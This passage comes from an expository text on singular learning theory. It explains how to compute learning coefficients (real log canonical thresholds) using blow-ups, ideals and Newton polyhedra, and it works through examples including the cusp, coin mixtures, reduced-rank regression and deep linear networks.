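The orders also agree with those Blickle and Lazarsfeld give for a closely related ideal, the one generated by x² and y³, in *An informal introduction to multiplier ideals*. They find 2, 3 and 6 for the ideal and 1, 2 and 4 for the Jacobian. Their complex threshold is 5/6, which equals the real threshold here. It is twice 5/12 because K contains the square of f.

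The volume V(ε) provides a check that uses no blow-ups. If we drop the constant in K, the condition K ≤ ε becomes |b² − a³| ≤ √ε. Put a = ε^(1/6)A and b = ε^(1/4)B. The condition turns into |B² − A³| ≤ 1, and areas are multiplied by ε^(1/6 + 1/4) = ε^(5/12). The region in A and B extends to infinity along the two branches, but each branch narrows like A^(−3/2), so the total area is finite, about 7.96. Restricting a and b to [−1, 1] cuts off the ends of the branches, and the area in the original coordinates is approximately

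7.96 ε^(5/12) − 4 ε^(1/2).

The correction's exponent is the other candidate in the table. The two exponents differ by only 1/12, so the correction shrinks slowly relative to the leading term. It is still 23% of that term at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 5% at ε = 10⁻¹².

An unnecessary blow-up would not change the answer. Suppose we blew up an ordinary point of E₃, where f is s⁶ times a nonzero factor and the Jacobian is s⁴ times another nonzero factor. On the new curve, f would vanish to order 6 and the Jacobian to order 5, so the curve's candidate would be 6/12, which is larger than 5/12.

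### Replacing K by a sum of squares

Most practical calculations simplify K before resolving its singularities. Suppose f and g are non-negative and f ≥ cg near a point, for some constant c > 0. Then the λ of f is at least the λ of g, because the region where f < ε lies inside the region where g < ε/c and so has no more volume. Two functions that bound each other up to positive constants therefore have the same λ and m.

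An upper bound on the loss alone still gives an upper bound on λ. Since (b² − a³)² is at most 2(b⁴ + a⁶), its λ is at most that of b⁴ + a⁶, which the sum rule gives as 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. The blow-ups prove that the cusp's λ is no smaller than this.

For regression with normal noise, K is half the average squared difference between the model's function and the true one. Suppose this difference is a polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients that depend on the parameters. Aoyagi proves that K then lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients. If v is the vector of coefficients, K is half of vᵀCv, where C contains averages of products of powers of the inputs. When C is positive definite, K is at least the sum of squares times half the smallest eigenvalue of C, and at most the sum times half the largest.

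Aoyagi assumes that the inputs have a positive density on a region with positive volume, which makes C positive definite. With discrete inputs, C can fail to be positive definite. If the difference is a + bx² and x takes only the values −1 and 1, then x² is always 1 and K is proportional to (a + b)². That loss has λ = 1/2, whereas a² + b² has λ = 1.

Lin proves a similar result for models of a variable with finitely many outcomes. If the true probabilities qᵢ are all positive, K is comparable near a true parameter to the sum of (pᵢ(w) − qᵢ)². The proof applies the inequality

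c₁(t − 1)² ≤ −log t + t − 1 ≤ c₂(t − 1)², for t near 1,

to each ratio t = pᵢ(w)/qᵢ. Multiplying by qᵢ and summing gives K in the middle, because the terms t − 1 cancel when both sets of probabilities add up to 1. For multivariate normal models, the slides use the differences between the entries of the model's mean and covariance and the true ones.

A mixture of two coins shows how much this can save. With probability t a fair coin is tossed, and otherwise a coin that lands heads with probability ω. Let the true probability of heads be 1/2, and set ω = (1 + x)/2 and t = 1 − y. Then

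K = −½ log(1 − x²y²),

which is not a polynomial. But the model's probability of heads is 1/2 + xy/2, so its difference from the truth is a constant times xy. We can replace K by x²y², and λ = 1/2 with m = 2.

### Working with ideals

Once K is comparable to f₁² + ⋯ + f_k², the individual functions matter less than the ideal they generate. This is the set of all sums h₁f₁ + ⋯ + h_kf_k with analytic coefficients hᵢ. Lin defines the real log canonical threshold of an ideal as the smallest pole of

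∫ (f₁² + ⋯ + f_k²)^(−z/2) φ(w) dw.

The exponent is −z/2 because the sum of squares takes the place of the square of a single function. By Lin's theorem, the threshold is 2λ and the multiplicity is m whenever K lies between two positive multiples of this sum. For the cusp, the ideal is generated by b² − a³ alone, and the threshold is 5/6.

The threshold does not depend on the choice of generators. If g₁, …, g_l generate the same ideal, each gⱼ is a combination of the fᵢ with coefficients bounded on a closed and bounded set. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the gⱼ² is then at most a constant times the sum of the fᵢ². Swapping the fᵢ and gⱼ gives the opposite bound, so the two sums have the same λ and m.

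For example, take a regression on two uncorrelated inputs with slopes a − b² and ab, both with true value 0. K is proportional to

(a − b²)² + a²b².

The two terms share both parameters, so the sum rule does not apply yet. Since ab = b(a − b²) + b³, the pair a − b² and b³ generates the same ideal as a − b² and ab. The substitution a′ = a − b² has Jacobian 1 and turns the generators into a′ and b³, so we can replace K by a′² + b⁶. The sum rule now gives λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and m = 1, without a blow-up.

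One set of generators can replace another only if each set can be written in terms of the other. Deleting the generator ab would leave (a − b²)², which has λ = 1/2.

Other changes of variables are allowed if the calculation includes the Jacobian. Drton and colleagues state the rule for maps whose parameter space, apart from a set of volume zero, divides into finitely many pieces on which the map is one-to-one with an analytic inverse. The threshold at a point is then the smallest threshold among the points that the map sends to it.

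### Finding the smallest value

A resolution at one point gives only the local coefficient at that point. Homogeneity can reduce the search for the smallest local coefficient to a few points. A function is homogeneous in some of the coordinates if multiplying them by t multiplies the function by a fixed power of t. Suppose every generator of the ideal is homogeneous in w₁, …, wⱼ, possibly with different powers. Then, among points that agree in the remaining coordinates, the local coefficient is smallest where w₁, …, wⱼ are all zero.

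To see why, multiply the first j coordinates of a true parameter w by t, where 0 < t < 1. This changes each generator only by a constant factor, so the new point has the same threshold as w. As t goes to zero, these points come arbitrarily close to the point where those j coordinates are zero, so the threshold there cannot be larger than at w.

Drton and colleagues also require the prior to be homogeneous in the same coordinates, and its value where those coordinates are all zero to be at least a fixed fraction of its values nearby. A constant prior satisfies both conditions, so the rule covers every smooth positive prior.

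The loss a²(a² + b²) has the homogeneous generators a² and ab, so its learning coefficient at the origin, 1/2, is also its global coefficient. Multiplying a by t² and b by t³ multiplies the cusp's generator, b² − a³, by t⁶, so the same shrinking argument shows that the origin has the smallest coefficient, even though this generator is not homogeneous. The argument fails for a polynomial such as (w + 1)(w − 1)², which has neither kind of scaling.

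When no scaling is available, it would help to know in advance which true parameters to examine. The smallest threshold does not always occur at a point where the power series starts at the highest degree, although Lin concludes that it must from a conjecture he puts forward. For example, the loss (x² + y² + z²)²(x − 1)² starts at degree 4 at the origin, where λ is 3/4. On the rest of its zero set, the plane x = 1, it starts at degree 2, and λ is only 1/2.

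True parameters on the boundary of W need separate treatment. Lin shows that cutting the parameter space at such a point can raise the threshold but cannot lower it, so a calculation that ignores the boundary gives a lower bound on the threshold at that point.

Leaving out a chart has the opposite effect, because the minimum is taken over fewer candidates and the result is only an upper bound. After the first blow-up of the cusp, one chart is finished and gives 1/2, but the minimum, 5/12, comes from the other chart. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives a general formula that is an upper bound for this reason, since its proof reaches normal crossing form only near points where a certain matrix has the required rank. If the matrix has that rank at every nonzero value of one group of parameters, no region is left out and the bound is exact. Otherwise,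 proving that the bound is exact requires resolving K near the points where the rank condition fails and checking that no smaller candidate appears there.

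## Newton polyhedra as a shortcut

Resolving the cusp loss (b² − a³)² took three blow-ups, and only the last one determined λ. We can get the same value, 5/12, from the exponents of the three monomials in the expanded loss. Varchenko introduced this method in 1976.

### The recipe

The Newton polyhedron of K depends on which monomials have nonzero coefficients in the power series of K around a true parameter, placed at the origin. The exponents of each such monomial give a point, so x²y⁴ gives (2, 4). The polyhedron is the convex hull of all points that are at least as large as one of these in every coordinate.

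Now follow the diagonal (t, …, t) outwards from the origin until it enters the polyhedron. The value of t at the entry point is called the distance. The recipe is

λ = 1/t, and m = the codimension of the smallest face that contains the entry point.

The codimension of a face is the number of parameters minus its dimension. With two parameters, m = 1 if the diagonal enters the polyhedron through the interior of an edge, and m = 2 if it enters at a corner.

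For K = x² + y⁴, the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The edge between them lies on the line 2p + q = 4, where p and q are the exponents of x and y. Setting p = q = t gives t = 4/3, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1, which agrees with the sum rule.

The recipe also covers cases that the sum and product rules can't handle. One example is a regression on three uncorrelated inputs with slopes ab, ac and bc, all with true value 0. K is proportional to a²b² + a²c² + b²c², and each pair of terms shares a parameter. The three exponent points form a triangle in the plane where the exponents add up to 4. The diagonal passes through the middle of the triangle at t = 4/3, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1.

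For an ideal, we plot the monomials of its generators, which give the same polyhedron as the monomials of all its functions. Summing the squares of the generators doubles the polyhedron, so the recipe gives 2λ when applied to the ideal. For the mixture of two coins, xy generates the ideal, so the diagonal enters the polyhedron at the corner (1, 1), which again gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

If the prior density is proportional to |w₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |w_d|^(h_d), the ray t(h₁ + 1, …, h_d + 1) replaces the diagonal. Lin (2013), in *Singular Learning Theory Part II*, illustrates this with the ideal generated by x⁴, x²y, xy³ and y⁴. Under a uniform prior, the diagonal enters the polyhedron through the edge from (0, 4) to (2, 1) at t = 8/5, so λ = 5/16 and m = 1. If the density is proportional to |x|, the ray (2t, t) enters at the corner (2, 1) when t = 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. In Lin's slides τ means h +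 1, but in Lin's paper on ideals it means h.

### Why the exponents are enough

A weighted blow-up gives each coordinate wⱼ a whole-number weight vⱼ, not all zero, and substitutes wⱼ = s^(vⱼ)uⱼ. As s goes to zero, the coordinates shrink at rates set by their weights. An ordinary blow-up of the origin has all weights equal to 1. The last curve in the resolution of the cusp came from a = s²v and b = s³v, which have weights 2 and 3.

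A monomial with exponents p₁, …, p_d picks up the factor s^(v₁p₁ + ⋯ + v_dp_d). Let N be the smallest of these powers among the monomials in K. Then K vanishes to order N where s = 0, and the Jacobian vanishes to order v₁ + ⋯ + v_d − 1. The monomial rule gives the candidate

(v₁ + ⋯ + v_d)/N.

The equation v₁p₁ + ⋯ + v_dp_d = N describes a hyperplane that touches the polyhedron from below. The diagonal crosses it at t = N/(v₁ + ⋯ + v_d), which is the reciprocal of the candidate. The smallest candidate therefore belongs to the last hyperplane the diagonal crosses, which it reaches as it enters the polyhedron. If the diagonal enters at a corner or another low-dimensional face, it crosses several hyperplanes at once, and their candidates tie, which raises m.

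For the cusp, K = b⁴ − 2a³b² + a⁶. Its terms have exponents (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0) in (a, b), and these points lie on the line 2p + 3q = 12. The diagonal p = q = t meets this line at t = 12/5, so λ = 1/t = 5/12.

The weights can also be used to prove that λ is at most 1/t for every analytic K. The weights of a hyperplane through the entry point define a box where each |wⱼ| is at most a small constant times ε^(vⱼ/N). Every monomial in K is at most of order ε in this box, so K is at most a constant times ε there. The box has volume proportional to ε^(1/t), so V(ε) cannot shrink faster than ε^(1/t). The recipe can therefore err only by overestimating λ, which happens when terms of K cancel each other on a large enough region outside the box.

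### A logarithm at an isolated minimum

Let K = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁶, which comes, up to a constant, from a regression with slopes x², xy and y³ on three uncorrelated inputs. K is zero only at the origin. The exponent points are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 6), and (2, 2) is a corner of the Newton polyhedron because it lies below the line through the other two. The diagonal (t, t) enters the polyhedron at this corner, where t = 2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

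The two edges that meet at this corner have weights (1, 1) and (2, 1), with N = 4 and N = 6. Their candidates are 2/4 and 3/6. We can see both in one chart by setting x = r²s and y = rs:

K = r⁶s⁴(1 + r² + s²), with Jacobian r²s.

Both r and s give the candidate 1/2, and they vanish together at the origin of the chart.

The area confirms the result. If K ≤ ε, then each of its three terms is at most ε. Conversely, if each term is at most ε/3, then K ≤ ε. It is therefore enough to find the area A(ε) of the region where x⁴, x²y² and y⁶ are all at most ε, since V(ε) lies between A(ε/3) and A(ε), up to the constant prior density. In the quadrant where x and y are positive:

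- For y between 0 and ε^(1/4), x can go up to ε^(1/4). This part has area √ε.
- For y between ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/6), x can go up to √ε/y. The area is √ε log(ε^(1/6)/ε^(1/4)), which is (1/12)√ε log(1/ε).

Adding these and multiplying by four gives

A(ε) = 4√ε (1 + (1/12) log(1/ε)).

The formula for the loss a²b² was the same, with 1/2 in place of 1/12. The term y⁶ cuts off the arm of the region along the y-axis, but the arm still runs from ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/6), and the number of doublings between these lengths grows like log(1/ε). With y⁴ instead of y⁶, both lengths would be ε^(1/4) and the logarithm would disappear. The point (2, 2) would then be the midpoint of an edge of the polyhedron instead of a corner.

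The logarithmic term exceeds the other term only when log(1/ε) is greater than 12, which means ε below about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

### When the recipe is exact

Each bounded face of the polyhedron has a face polynomial, which consists of the function's terms whose exponents lie on that face. Varchenko's nondegeneracy condition requires that no face polynomial vanish together with all its partial derivatives at a point whose coordinates are all nonzero. When this condition holds, a toric blow-up, which is a set of charts built from weights, resolves the function.

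The recipe needs a correction for functions that change sign. Jaudon (2026) proves in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* that the threshold of a nondegenerate function is the smaller of 1 and 1/t if some face polynomial is zero at a point with no zero coordinates. For example, x + y is nondegenerate and has 1/t = 2, but its threshold is 1. Lin's statement of the theorem for functions omits the cap at 1.

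The omission doesn't affect learning coefficients. Since K is never negative, neither are its face polynomials, so a face polynomial has a minimum wherever it is zero, and its derivatives vanish there. For K, nondegeneracy therefore means that every face polynomial is positive whenever all coordinates are nonzero.

Lin's condition for ideals, sum-of-squares nondegeneracy, requires that the generators' face polynomials have no common zero at which all coordinates are nonzero. Lin proves this is equivalent to Varchenko's condition for the sum of the squared generators, and that the choice of generators doesn't matter. The ideal generated by x + y fails Lin's condition even though the function x + y meets Varchenko's. An ideal generated by monomials always meets Lin's condition, because a sum of squared monomials is positive when no coordinate is zero. All the examples so far except the cusp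 have ideals generated by monomials.

The loss (x − y)² is the simplest failure. Its points (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) lie on the line p + q = 2, so t = 1 and the recipe gives λ = 1. The true value is 1/2, as for (a + b)². A blow-up with x = s and y = sv shows what the recipe misses:

K = s²(1 − v)², with Jacobian s.

The curve s = 0 gives the candidate 1, and the line v = 1 gives 1/2. The recipe counts only candidates that come from weights on the original coordinates, so it misses the 1/2. Changing the coordinates to u = x − y and y fixes this. Then K = u², the diagonal enters the polyhedron at t = 2, and λ = 1/2.

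In this example, a toric blow-up resolves a degenerate function. Jaudon's statement that the blow-up resolves f exactly when f is nondegenerate therefore can't hold for functions with repeated factors.

The cusp loss is also degenerate, since (b² − a³)² vanishes along the whole cusp. Here too the recipe misses a candidate, the one from the cusp itself, but that candidate is 1/2, which is larger than 5/12, so the recipe's answer is correct. For a degenerate loss, 1/t is an upper bound on λ and may or may not equal it.

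Degeneracy also makes it unsafe to drop terms. For a nondegenerate function, only the terms on bounded faces affect λ. Lin's counterexample for the degenerate case is (x + y)² + y⁴, where y⁴ lies above the only edge. The correct value is λ = 3/4, which we get by using u = x + y as a coordinate. The recipe gives 1, and dropping y⁴ leaves a loss with λ = 1/2.

### Finding good coordinates for two parameters

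With two parameters, some change of coordinates always makes the recipe exact. Most papers on this result study oscillatory integrals, which have e^(iNK) in place of e^(−NK), but the exponent is the same λ when K is non-negative. According to *Stability of oscillatory integral asymptotics in two dimensions* (2011), the distance t is at most 1/λ in every coordinate system. Varchenko proved that equality holds in some analytic coordinate system. Such coordinates are called adapted, and they can be reached by replacing x with x − φ(y) or y with y − φ(x) for some power series φ.

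Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues test whether the recipe gives the correct λ by factoring the face polynomial of each edge, ignoring the factors x and y. The recipe is correct if no remaining factor appears more than t times. In (x − y)², the factor x − y appears twice and t = 1, so the polynomial fails the test. In the cusp loss, b² − a³ appears twice and t = 12/5, so the loss passes even though it is degenerate.

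When the test fails, the offending factor has the form y − cx^p, or the same with x and y exchanged. Taking this factor as a new coordinate increases the distance, and then we repeat the test. Consider

K = ((1 − x)y − x)².

The first edge contains (y − x)², and the recipe gives 1. Replacing y by y + x turns the loss into ((1 − x)y − x²)², and the recipe gives 3/4. Replacing y by y + x² then gives 2/3, and replacing y by y + x³ gives 5/8. The values approach the true coefficient, 1/2, but never reach it, because each replacement removes only one term of the infinite series y = x/(1 − x) = x + x² + x³ + ⋯. If we add x⁸ to the original loss, the procedure stops after the third replacement with the correct value, 5/8.

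Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm that always stops. For a polynomial of degree d_x in x and d_y in y, they prove that fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x replacements are enough. If the test still fails after that, λ is 1 divided by the largest number of times a factor is repeated. In the example above, the factor appears twice, so λ = 1/2.

They apply the algorithm to polynomial neural networks with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Their one-layer network can be checked by hand. Its weight matrix has rows (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁²) and (θ₁², θ₂²), and the true function is 0, so K is comparable to

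(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴.

The recipe gives 1 in the original coordinates. With u = θ₁ + θ₂ as a coordinate, it gives the correct value, 3/4.

The algorithm finds the local coefficient at the origin, but with two parameters the global coefficient is not much harder to find. Where the zero set is a smooth curve and K has the curve's equation as a factor exactly k times, λ = 1/k. Only finitely many other points remain, and each can be moved to the origin in turn. Some may have irrational coordinates, which the algorithm can't yet handle.

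In adapted coordinates, the recipe always gives the correct λ but can give the wrong m. The loss (x² − y²)² has exponent points (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), so the diagonal enters the polyhedron at the midpoint of an edge. The recipe correctly gives λ = 1/2 but wrongly gives m = 1. In the coordinates u = x − y and v = x + y, the loss is u²v² and m = 2. *The asymptotic behavior of degenerate oscillatory integrals in two dimensions* (2008) attributes the exact rule to Varchenko: the logarithm appears if and only if the diagonal meets a corner in some adapted coordinate system.

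### Three or more parameters

Vladimir Arnold conjectured that a Newton polyhedron in suitable coordinates would determine the behaviour of oscillatory integrals in any number of variables. Varchenko disproved this for three or more variables, as *On adapted coordinate systems* (2007) recounts.

The Newton polyhedron recipe can give the wrong learning coefficient when the zero set of K is a cone. Let y = (a² + b² − c²)x plus normal noise, with true slope 0, so that K is proportional to (a² + b² − c²)². Blowing up the origin gives two candidates, 3/4 from the new surface and 1/2 from the cone, and λ is the smaller one, 1/2. The recipe gives 3/4, and no analytic change of coordinates that keeps the origin fixed can improve it.

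To prove this, we can write K as f², up to a constant. In any coordinates, the quadratic part of f has a 3 × 3 matrix with nonzero determinant, so we can choose three nonzero entries, one in each row and column. Each entry corresponds to a quadratic monomial in f, and the average of the three exponent points is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The polyhedron of K is twice that of f, so it contains (4/3, 4/3, 4/3). Every monomial in K has degree at least 4, so the polyhedron contains no point (t, t, t) with t < 4/3. The distance is therefore always 4/3.

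With two parameters, a factor that is repeated too often always describes a smooth curve, which a change of coordinates can turn into an axis. With three parameters, the factor can describe a singular surface, like the cone at its tip. No change of coordinates makes such a surface flat, so this kind of calculation needs a blow-up first.

### Statistical models and software

Lin credits Watanabe and Yamazaki with first applying Varchenko's method to statistical models. They used it for functions, and Lin extended it to ideals. The method also works for a network with two tanh units.

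*An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2010) applies the Newton polyhedron method to trees of binary variables in which only the leaves are observed. The difficult case is when some inner nodes separate only uncorrelated leaves, because the set of true parameters is then singular. If every inner node has three neighbours and all n leaves are uncorrelated, Zwiernik's formula gives λ = 3n/4 for n > 3. With ten leaves, λ is 7.5, whereas the BIC would use 17.5, half the tree's 4n − 5 = 35 parameters.

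*Programs as Singularities* (2025) treats the code of a Turing machine as a parameter and defines a Newton polyhedron for it. The polyhedron contains some information about which combinations of errors change the machine's output.

Lin wrote a library for the algebra system Singular that computes the polyhedron of an ideal, its distance for a given monomial density, and whether the ideal is sum-of-squares nondegenerate. Lin's 2013 slides show a version for another system, Macaulay2, applied to the nine-parameter mixture for the patient data. The true distribution gives all nine cells the same probability, and the chosen parameter mixes two uniform components equally.

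The library first returns a threshold of 8 with m = 1, and warns that this is only an upper bound. The cause is four generators such as

b₂ + d₂ + 2t(b₂ − d₂),

where t is now the deviation of the mixing weight from 1/2. This generator contains b₂ and d₂ as separate linear terms, so the recipe treats both as fixed by the data, when only one combination of them is. Lin takes each of the four generators as a new coordinate. The ideal then consists of these four coordinates and the products a₁d₁, a₁d₂, a₂d₁ and a₂d₂. It is a monomial ideal, and the library returns the exact threshold, 6, with m = 2.

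The local coefficient at this parameter is therefore 3, compared with the first bound of 4. It is not the global coefficient, because Lin finds a smaller value, 5/2, for the same true distribution at parameters where the mixing weight is 0 or 1.

Newer programs give exact answers for narrower classes of functions without requiring the user to choose coordinates. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) provides SageMath code that computes the threshold and multiplicity for products of linear functions, including repeated factors. The code handles (x − y)² and (x² − y²)², for which the basic recipe gives a wrong λ or m.

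Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also published their two-parameter algorithm as SageMath code. For a five-layer network that uses squaring as its activation function, expanding the polynomial took 154 seconds and running the algorithm took 66. For a four-layer network that uses fourth powers instead, the calculation did not finish within an hour.

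## Reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks

The losses so far had only a few parameters each. Reduced-rank regression is a linear network with one hidden layer of any size, and its learning coefficient is known exactly for every size and every true distribution the network can represent.

### The model

The network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs. It predicts

y = BAx + standard normal noise,

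where A is an H × N matrix and B is an M × H matrix. The product BA has rank at most H (the rank is the number of linearly independent rows), and this limit gives the model its name. The true distribution has the same form with a fixed matrix C in place of BA, and r is the rank of C.

We write ‖P‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix P. If the average of xxᵀ is invertible, K lies between two positive multiples of ‖BA − C‖², so we can use ‖BA − C‖² in its place. The true parameters are the pairs (A, B) with BA = C. There are always infinitely many, because replacing A by GA and B by BG⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible H × H matrix G.

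The learning coefficient depends on C only through its rank r, because invertible changes of coordinates for the inputs and outputs turn C into a matrix with r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and they change the loss by at most constant factors.

### The theorem of 2005

*Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) gives λ and m in four cases, the last of which has two subcases.

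| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r is even | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r is odd | the same expression plus 1/8 | 2 |

The third row covers a very wide hidden layer. Its value, MN/2, is the learning coefficient of ordinary linear regression with an unrestricted M × N matrix, so extra hidden units do not raise λ further.

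With M = N = H = 1, the model is the regression with slope ab. The last row gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2 for a zero slope (r = 0), and the fourth row gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for a nonzero slope (r = 1). Both results match those from direct integration.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, list the values of λ for three inputs and five outputs:

| Hidden units | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
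|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| 2 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

The multiplicity is 1 except with three hidden units and r = 0, where it is 2. The last entry in each row is H(M + N − H)/2, half the dimension of the set of matrices that the network can represent. Statisticians who use the BIC to choose a rank usually take this dimension as the parameter count. With three hidden units and r = 0, the BIC penalty is therefore (15/2) log n, when the correct penalty is (9/2) log n. Drton and Plummer use this gap to explain why the BIC tends to choose too small a rank in simulations.

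The correct penalty depends on the true rank r, which is the quantity the analysis is meant to find. Drton and Plummer's criterion avoids this problem by averaging over the possible true ranks, with weights that depend on the data.

### An outline of the proof

The original proof uses recursive blow-ups. We can derive the whole table from one type of blow-up and the rules for sums and products.

**Reduce to a true matrix of zero.** Let C have ones in its first r diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. Divide P = BA into four blocks, with P₁₁ of size r × r. The entries of P₁₁ − I, P₁₂, P₂₁ and P₂₂ generate the ideal. Near a true parameter P₁₁ is invertible, so we can replace P₂₂ by

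P₂₂ − P₂₁P₁₁⁻¹P₁₂

without changing the ideal. This matrix is itself a product B′A′, in which B′ has size (M − r) × (H − r) and A′ has size (H − r) × (N − r). The entries of A′, B′ and the other three blocks can all serve as independent coordinates. The three blocks have r(M + N − r) entries between them, and each contributes 1/2 to λ. Therefore

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ₀,

where λ₀ is the learning coefficient of a network with N − r inputs, H − r hidden units, M − r outputs and a true matrix of zero.

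**Blow up A = 0.** Now let C = 0, and write N, H and M for the sizes of this smaller network. In one chart, A is a number a times a matrix whose top left entry is 1, and the Jacobian is a^(HN−1). Subtract multiples of the first row of that matrix from its other rows, and make the opposite change to the columns of B. The matrix then has the first row (1, p), zeros below the 1, and a smaller matrix A″ in the remaining corner. If b is the first column of the new B and B″ is the rest, then

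BA = a (b, bp + B″A″).

The entries of ab and aB″A″ generate the same ideal as the entries of BA, so we can replace the loss by

a²(|b|² + ‖B″A″‖²).

The other charts differ from this one only in how they number the inputs and hidden units.

**Apply the rules.** The factor a², with its Jacobian, has coefficient HN/2. The M squares in |b|² contribute M/2. The term ‖B″A″‖² is the original problem with one input and one hidden unit fewer, and by homogeneity its smallest coefficient is at A″ = 0 and B″ = 0. So, for a fixed number of outputs M,

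λ₀(H, N) = the smaller of HN/2 and M/2 + λ₀(H − 1, N − 1).

Repeating the step until no rows or columns are left gives

λ₀ = ½ × the smallest value of sM + (H − s)(N − s),

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 to the smaller of H and N.

This expression is quadratic in s, with its minimum at s = (H + N − M)/2. If that value is a whole number in the allowed range, it gives the fourth row of the theorem. If it lies halfway between two allowed whole numbers, both minimize the expression over the allowed values, which adds 1/8 to λ and raises m to 2. If it lies outside the range, the nearest endpoint gives one of the first three rows. Adding r back to each size and r(M + N − r)/2 to λ₀ gives the formulas for general r.

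Geometrically, s is the rank of A. The matrices A of rank s form a set of codimension (H − s)(N − s), where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set. For each such A, the equation BA = 0 puts sM independent conditions on B. The set of true parameters for which A has rank s therefore has codimension sM + (H − s)(N − s), and λ₀ is half its smallest value over s.

### Two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs

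For M = N = H = 2, the theorem gives:

| True rank r | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

The network has eight parameters, so counting them as in a regular model would give λ = 4 for every r.

We can check the value 3/2 by looking at the set of true parameters for r = 0. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, divide the set BA = 0 into three pieces:

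- A = 0, which has codimension 4;
- B = 0, which also has codimension 4;
- A and B both singular, with BA = 0, which has codimension 3.

The last piece has codimension 3 because three conditions define it. The first two are det A = 0 and det B = 0. If both matrices have rank 1, the outputs of A form a line in the plane, and B sends a line to zero. The third condition is that these two lines coincide, which is required for BA = 0.

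At the point where A has a single 1 in the top left corner and B has a single 1 in the bottom right corner, small changes α in A and β in B shift the entries of BA, to first order, by β₁₁, α₂₁ + β₂₁, α₂₂ and 0. Three of the entries can vary independently, which matches the codimension. Near this point, K is therefore comparable to a sum of three squares, and the local coefficient is 3/2.

This calculation proves that the global coefficient is at most 3/2. The blow-up proves that it can't be smaller. It turns the loss into

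a²(b₁² + b₂² + t²(c₁² + c₂²)), with Jacobian a³.

The factor a² gives the first candidate, 2. In the bracket, b₁² + b₂² contributes 1 and t²(c₁² + c₂²) contributes 1/2, so the second candidate is 3/2.

The Newton polyhedron recipe gives a learning coefficient of 2 in the original coordinates. Every monomial in ‖BA‖² has degree 4 in eight parameters, and the diagonal enters the polyhedron at t = 1/2. The loss is degenerate because BA can be zero even when every entry of A and B is nonzero, so 2 is only an upper bound.

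### Local values that differ from the global one

At a true parameter where A = 0 and B is invertible, the local coefficient is 2 rather than 3/2. Near this point, multiplying A by B changes its norm by at most constant factors, so ‖BA‖² is comparable to ‖A‖², which is a sum of four squares. Graziani's result for maps of constant rank gives the same value, since the derivative of the map (A, B) ↦ BA has rank 4 at every nearby true parameter.

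The reduction we used for the theorem also works near any given pair of matrices. For r = 0 it gives:

| Rank of A | Rank of B | Local λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

The origin has the same local learning coefficient as the typical points of the largest piece, even though the Fisher matrix has rank 0 at the origin and rank 3 at those points.

It is easy to choose an exceptional point by accident. Someone who sets A to zero and draws B at random will almost certainly get an invertible B, and a correct estimate there is 2, which would look one third too high compared with the global value. As the sample size n grows, the posterior weight near such a point shrinks like n^(−1/2) relative to the weight near a point where λ is 3/2.

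For r = 1, the reduction to a true matrix of zero leaves three squares and the loss of a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which is the square of a product of two numbers. At every true parameter, the three squares contribute 3/2 to the local coefficient and the smaller network's loss contributes 1/2, so the whole network has λ = 2. The multiplicity is 2 only where both numbers are zero.

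For r = 2, both A and B must be invertible. The four entries of BA can serve as coordinates near every true parameter, so again λ = 2 everywhere, this time with m = 1.

### More than two layers

A deep linear network multiplies L matrices, W_L ⋯ W₁, with no nonlinear function between them. It can represent only linear maps, but its loss is a polynomial of degree 2L. Let H₀ be the number of inputs, H_L the number of outputs, and H₁, …, H_(L−1) the widths of the hidden layers.

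Aoyagi found the learning coefficient for any depth in 2024, and Aoyagi's 2025 paper restates the result. To apply it, subtract the true rank r from every width and sort the results in increasing order, D₀ ≤ D₁ ≤ ⋯ ≤ D_L. Then:

1. Let ℓ be the largest index for which D₀ + ⋯ + D_ℓ ≥ ℓD_ℓ.
2. Let S = D₀ + ⋯ + D_ℓ.
3. Let a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈S/ℓ⌉ is S/ℓ rounded up. This is a whole number from 1 to ℓ.

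The learning coefficient and multiplicity are

λ = r(H₀ + H_L − r)/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − (D₀² + ⋯ + D_ℓ²)/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

Layers that are much wider than the narrowest ones drop out of the formula, apart from the input and output widths in the first term. For L = 2, the formula reduces to the 2005 theorem.

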